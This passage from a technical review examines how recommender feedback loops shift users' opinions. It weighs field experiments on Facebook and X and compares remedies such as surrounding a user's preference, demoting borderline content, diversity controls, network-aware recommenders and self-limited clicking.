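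Items affect opinions less than many simulations assume, and the null results help to show how much less. In the single-user model, opinions run from −1 to 1. If posts from the user's own side count as 1, posts from the other side as −1 and the rest as 0, the treatment in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues lowered the average item from 0.33 to 0.08. In the long run, the opinion should move by that difference, 0.25, times r/(p+r), the feed's share of the final opinion. The experiment ruled out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the opinion moved by less than 0.06, so the feed's share must be below about a quarter.

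The running example in this model gave the feed a weight of one half, and Davidson and Ye's main simulations gave it more. Their runs with stronger anchors, in which spread and extremity fell, were within the limit.

This limit assumes that three months is long enough for opinions to settle and that every post from a like-minded source counts as a political message. If only the 7% of posts about politics carry a position and the rest are neutral, the treatment changed the average item by less than 0.02, and the trial sets no limit. Models with one issue and only opinionated items don't account for neutral posts, which may be the main reason they predict larger effects than the Facebook trials found.

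The X results are hard to fit to the same rule. With the accounts a user follows held fixed, the algorithm raised conservative posts by only about two percentage points more than liberal ones. An averaging user would therefore move by at most 0.02, but the measured effect corresponds to about 0.06. Newly followed accounts could explain the gap, since they added around nine percentage points of conservative posts, but the feed's share would then have to be about two thirds. Both studies are uncertain enough that a single value for this share could fit them. It seems more likely that some posts are more persuasive than others, and that replacing news reports with activists' posts has a larger effect than the change in the number of left and right posts suggests.

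Two assumptions about how people respond to opposing views also look doubtful. On Facebook, cross-cutting content rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed without any measurable increase in polarisation, which counts against the backlash that Kasirzadeh and Evans assume. The result also counts against simple averaging, which predicts that people should have become more moderate. On X, Democrats saw more conservative posts and hardly changed their views, which fits models in which people are influenced less by views further from their own.

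Direct conversation may affect opinions differently from scrolling through a feed. Starnini and colleagues describe experiments in which people's opinions became more extreme and their hostility grew after they interacted in like-minded groups, while hostility fell after they interacted in mixed ones. This supports the reinforcing rule for discussion, but the Facebook result suggests that scrolling past like-minded posts has a much weaker effect.

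Experiments have not yet measured the parameters that govern the feedback loop. No trial has estimated platform susceptibility b separately from peer susceptibility a, although the consensus result of Wu and colleagues depends on both. Nobody has measured innate opinions on a real platform, because everyone researchers can recruit has already been exposed to other people and usually to a feed. Estimating the strength of the feedback would require following successive versions of a deployed model together with its users' opinions, and no experiment has done this. Gauthier and colleagues show that recommendations change whom people follow, but they do not report how quickly users drop those accounts, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

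## Changes to the algorithm or to user behaviour that weaken the loop

The reranking trials measured changes in people's attitudes but did not test whether the feedback loop weakened. Most proposals that target the loop itself use methods from control engineering, the study of how to keep a changing system near a chosen state. Nearly all of them sacrifice some engagement to make opinions steadier, and only one of those described here has run on a live platform.

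### Keeping preferences where they started

The most modest aim is to leave people as they were. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, pursue it in a model where users move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. As in the model of Lin and colleagues, a preference is a direction, and the match between user and item is the cosine of the angle between them:

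x(next) = x + b · match · item, rescaled to length 1

Here x is the user's preference and b the platform susceptibility.

In this model, a platform can easily earn high ratings by picking any item less than 90° from the user and showing it every time, because the user's preferences move toward the item. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle between user and item by 1 + b. At b = 0.1, a user who starts 30° from an item is about 13° away after ten showings and 5° away after twenty. The user's ratings rise throughout, so a platform that looks only at ratings has no reason to find out what the user originally wanted.

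Even if the algorithm recommends the available item closest to a user's preferences, those preferences still drift all the way to that item. Users who share a closest item therefore end up with the same preferences, an effect Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

Their solution is to recommend items that surround the user's preference. Suppose one item is 30° to the left of the preference and another is 30° to the right. If the recommender picks between them at random with equal probability, their pulls cancel and the preference hovers around its starting point. If the items are 20° and 40° away on opposite sides, the recommender has to show the nearer one about 61% of the time to balance the pulls.

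In general, a mix of items keeps a user's preference where it started only if that preference is the direction along which the mix is most concentrated (the dominant eigenvector of the average of item · itemᵀ). This condition fails when the items are too far apart. For example, an equal mix of items 50° to either side of the user's starting preference is most concentrated at right angles to it, and the preference eventually moves there.

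In the 30° example, the average match for the mix stays at 0.87 indefinitely, whereas the match for a single repeated item would start at 0.87 and approach 1. Keeping the user's preferences fixed therefore lowers the long-run rating by about 13%.

The method also needs a rich catalogue and knowledge of the starting preference. Dean and Morgenstern prove convergence only for users who become harder to influence over time. If a user's susceptibility stays constant, the preference keeps fluctuating. The starting preference is hard to learn because each item shown to test it also changes it. In principle, it can be recovered from noise-free ratings of a varied enough set of items, but Dean and Morgenstern leave a method for noisy ratings to future work.

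### Preference amplification and a test on Facebook

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, start from a common type of recommender that gives every item a score s for each user and predicts a like with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)). They assume that users like high-scoring items a little more than predicted. For a positive score,

actual chance − predicted chance = g · (1 − predicted chance) · 2.33 · s · exp(−s²)

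where g is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1. Items with negative scores get fewer likes than predicted by the mirror image of this rule.

With g = 0.5 and an item score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the actual chance is 79%. If the system corrects its prediction to 79%, the actual chance rises to 85%. A second correction raises it to 86%, and each further correction raises it again by a smaller amount. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary along every dimension the system uses, the only point where the system could stay is indifference to everything, and that the system moves away from that point.

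Amplification is nearly an assumption of this model, because the user's taste responds to the system's score for an item even if the user has never seen that item. The model is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for showing that the problem exists.

In simulations with 100,000 items, removing most of the problematic ones did not help users who were drawn to them. Even when such items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, their share of recommendations kept rising, because milder items led the system toward them. Slowing the system's learning worked better, and the feed stayed more varied when updates to the system's model of the user became progressively smaller. However, a system that learns slowly will also be slow to notice a real change of interest, and the simulations did not measure this drawback.

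Kalimeris and colleagues, three of whom worked at Facebook, considered it infeasible to change the learning rate of the company's live video recommender. They tested a simpler intervention, multiplying the recommender's scores for videos with borderline nudity by 0.1. The test included only users for whom such videos had made up, on average, more than a quarter of those shown over a week. It ran for three weeks with 37,000 users in each group. The treated users saw fewer and fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

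This is useful evidence that demoting content people appear to want need not reduce engagement. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because lower scores reduce exposure almost by definition and the researchers did not measure whether users' interest in the videos faded. They report statistical significance for the fall in exposure but not for the gain in interactions. Users who tire of borderline nudity also may not tire of political content from their own side.

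### Diversity as a control

De Pasquale and colleagues treat variety as something the platform can adjust. They take the crude recommender described earlier, which shows each user items at the end nearer to them on a scale from 0 to 1, and replace some of those items with random ones from the whole scale. They simulated 100 users over 30 steps, with 200 trials at each setting. One group of users started between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 0.7. Polarisation and engagement both fell as the random share rose.

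A short calculation shows that making 20% of items random narrows the final gap between the two groups only from 1 to 0.8. These users have no anchor, so without random items the groups' opinions move towards 0 and 1. With the 20% share, the average item is 0.9 for the upper group and 0.1 for the lower one, and opinions move towards those values. De Pasquale and colleagues take engagement to be proportional to opinion times item, so the upper group's engagement falls from 1 to 0.81. Keeping the groups at their starting average of 0.2 apart would take a random share of about 80%, if nobody crossed the midpoint.

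Adding random items for variety is wasteful because many of them interest nobody. De Pasquale and colleagues prefer a ranking that guarantees each viewpoint a minimum of exposure and otherwise picks the most relevant items. For example, a feed of ten posts might have to include two from the opposing side. If posts from the user's own side have a relevance of 0.8 and those from the opposing side average 0.2, picking the two at random lowers the feed's average relevance from 0.80 to 0.68. If the recommender can find two opposing posts with a relevance of 0.5, perhaps because they concern the user's own town, the average falls only to 0.74.

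The platform can also meet the minimum over many feeds instead of in each one. A proportional controller raises the scores of posts from any viewpoint that is behind schedule, by a bonus proportional to the shortfall. Suppose the target is 20 opposing posts in 100, and the user has seen 6 after 50 posts. By then 10 were due, so the shortfall is 4, and with a gain of 0.05 every opposing post gets a bonus of 0.2. The recommender can then make up the shortfall when the user is interested in politics.

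Guaranteeing creators a minimum level of exposure can also keep them on the platform. In one example, 210 users choose among three creators, who tend to leave if they get less than 10% of the recommendations. The first is popular, the second matters greatly to a group of ten users, and the third has little appeal to anyone. Ranking by relevance alone drives out the second and third, and the small group's satisfaction falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

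Guaranteeing each creator a 10% share reduces users' immediate satisfaction by about 13%, and more than three quarters of that loss comes from promoting the unwanted creator. A minimum that scales with demand avoids most of the loss. But a platform trying to limit polarisation might still accept the loss if the unwanted creator is the only one who expresses some viewpoint.

### Recommenders that use the social network

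A recommender that treats users separately does not account for how its effect on one user spreads to others. Suppose two friends each give a weight of 0.25 to their starting opinion, 0.25 to the opinion in the recommended item and 0.5 to the other's opinion. Raising the opinion in the first friend's item by 0.3 eventually raises that person's opinion by 0.10 and the other's by 0.05. Treating the friends separately leaves out the second effect, which is a third of the total.

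Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a recommender that accounts for such effects without observing opinions or friendships while it runs. Opinions and items are represented by numbers between −1 and 1. A neural network infers each user's opinion from how often they click on items at a given position. A Kalman filter, which tracks hidden quantities through noisy measurements, then estimates how far the item shown to each user moves the other users' opinions. The recommender uses these estimates to adjust all the items slightly in the direction expected to produce more clicks and fewer strong opinions. It waits 60 steps between adjustments so that opinions can settle and clicks accumulate.

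The test of the recommender consisted of 50 trials with 15 simulated users. About half of the users clicked more on items that expressed strong opinions on their own side, and the rest preferred items close to their own opinion. Compared with a version that ignored the network, the recommender had a polarisation cost about 9.3% lower and a click rate about 1.3% higher.

The polarisation cost measures how extreme opinions are rather than how divided they are. It adds up the squared distances by which opinions lie above 0.5 or below −0.5, so a population split evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 scores zero.

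Before the recommender can rely on clicks alone, its neural network has to learn from 500 preliminary rounds, and every user must state their opinion after each one. The number of influences to estimate also grows with the square of the population, from 225 for 15 users to a trillion for a million users.

Schüepp and colleagues propose a simpler rule. Their recommender averages the opinions of a user and everyone within a set number of steps in the social network, then recommends one of the five creators closest to that average. At zero steps, it uses only the user's own opinion.

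With 600 simulated users and 50 creators, this matching produced distinct clusters around the creators. Averaging over three steps greatly reduced the clustering. Satisfaction, measured by how close content was to users' opinions, stayed fairly high at three steps but was much lower at six. Increasing the average number of contacts from 11 to 21 also reduced clustering, even when the recommender only matched opinions.

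In a network of 600 users with 11 contacts each, three steps cover a large neighbourhood, since they would reach more than a thousand people if the users' circles didn't overlap. The recommender therefore shows people something close to the average of that neighbourhood, which breaks up clusters by making people more alike. Accurate predictions have much the same effect in the loop of Wu and colleagues, though nobody intends it. This counts as a remedy if the concern is separate camps, but not if it is a loss of variety.

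The rule also requires the platform to know everyone's opinion. A second simulation used the real friendship network of 4,039 Facebook users, but the researchers invented the opinions, giving similar ones to people in the same community.

### Users who limit their own clicks

People can weaken the loop without the platform's help. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh divide time into blocks. In each block, the user clicks on the first few recommendations and then ignores the rest, which lets their opinion drift back toward its starting point. Under a fixed policy, the number of clicks per block never changes. Under a decreasing policy, the user cuts that number by a constant factor after every block, for example by half. Under an adaptive policy, the user cuts it only if their opinion is still too far from its starting point at the end of the block.

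The table applies these rules to the earlier example of a user who starts at −1 while the platform keeps recommending +1, with p = 0.25, m = 0.20 and r = 0.55. Each block has eight items, and the user begins by clicking on all of them. The adaptive user makes three fewer clicks in the next block if the drift exceeds 0.1. The payoff is half the share of items clicked minus half the remaining drift.

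| Policy | Items clicked in the long run | Opinion after the last click of a block | Opinion at the end of a block | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, always click | 100% | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Decreasing | none | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 25% | 0.32 | −0.99 | 0.12 |

The proofs cover the general case in which the platform recommends one item forever. A user who always clicks ends up with the opinion the single-user model predicts. The decreasing policy brings the opinion all the way back, but only because the user eventually stops clicking. The adaptive policy keeps the opinion within the chosen tolerance at the end of each block and can always do at least as well as giving up.

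Within each block, though, the opinion of the adaptive user in the table swings from −0.99 to 0.32 and back, so someone who voted just after the second click would vote for the other side.

Recovery is quick in this example because each ignored item removes 56% of the drift. With the weights from the single-user model's running example, p = 0.15 and m = 0.70, each ignored item would remove only 18%. The platform loses three quarters of its clicks from the adaptive user and all its clicks from the decreasing user, so it has good reason to make it difficult to ignore recommendations.

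### When balance backfires

The benefit of adding opposing views depends on people moving toward what they read. If they move away from what they dislike, a balanced feed can do as much harm as a one-sided one. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, an article and its exact opposite have identical effects, because attraction to the first and repulsion from the second move the user in the same direction. A feed split evenly between the two would shift the user as far and as fast as the favoured article alone, and the user would dislike half of what they saw.

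In the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, more content from the other side produced no measurable backlash or moderation. Surrounding the user is safer than adding opposing views because it doesn't depend on either response. The user likes both items in the 30° example, so there is nothing to provoke a backlash. Surrounding the user also works under simple averaging, where a user at 0.3 who sees items at 0.1 and 0.5 equally often stays at 0.3 on average. The right proportions differ slightly between the two rules. With items 20° and 40° away, the nearer one would have to be shown 67% of the time if the angles were averaged, instead of 61%.

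### Correcting opinions is steering them

A platform can use the same mathematics to move a user's preference as to hold it in place. If the recommender in the 30° example showed one item 75% of the time instead of 50%, the user would drift about 20° toward it. Dean and Morgenstern prove their convergence result for any suitable target, then apply it with the user's starting preference as the target.

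The network-aware recommender is explicitly designed to steer people towards neutral opinions. Its objective penalises an opinion of 0.9 even if the person reached it on their own long before joining the platform. On some questions the moderate position is wrong, and a penalty on distance from neutral cannot account for that. Keeping preferences stationary avoids choosing an opinion for people but, like penalising preference shifts, still favours whatever they thought when they signed up.

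A minimum exposure requirement is easier to defend because it regulates what people see and lets them draw their own conclusions. Outsiders can also check it without estimating anyone's opinion, although someone still has to sort posts by viewpoint and decide how much exposure each viewpoint should get. The objection disappears entirely only when users limit their own clicks, because they choose both the target and the tolerance.

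### Remedies tested on their own assumptions

Apart from the Facebook test, the evidence for these remedies comes from proofs and simulations, and which remedy works depends largely on the rule they assume for how opinions change. Random items reduce polarisation in De Pasquale and colleagues' simulation because users average whatever they see. Lin and colleagues let creators adapt and found that random recommendations hastened the collapse into one or two groups. If the creators around a surrounded user could adapt, the two at 30° would both move toward that user. The user's preference would stay the same, but the variety that held it in place would disappear.

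The limits users set on their own clicking depend most heavily on the untested assumption that opinions return to their starting point once people stop clicking. If the algorithm's effect on X persisted because people kept following the accounts it had recommended, clicking less may achieve little unless people also unfollow some of those accounts.
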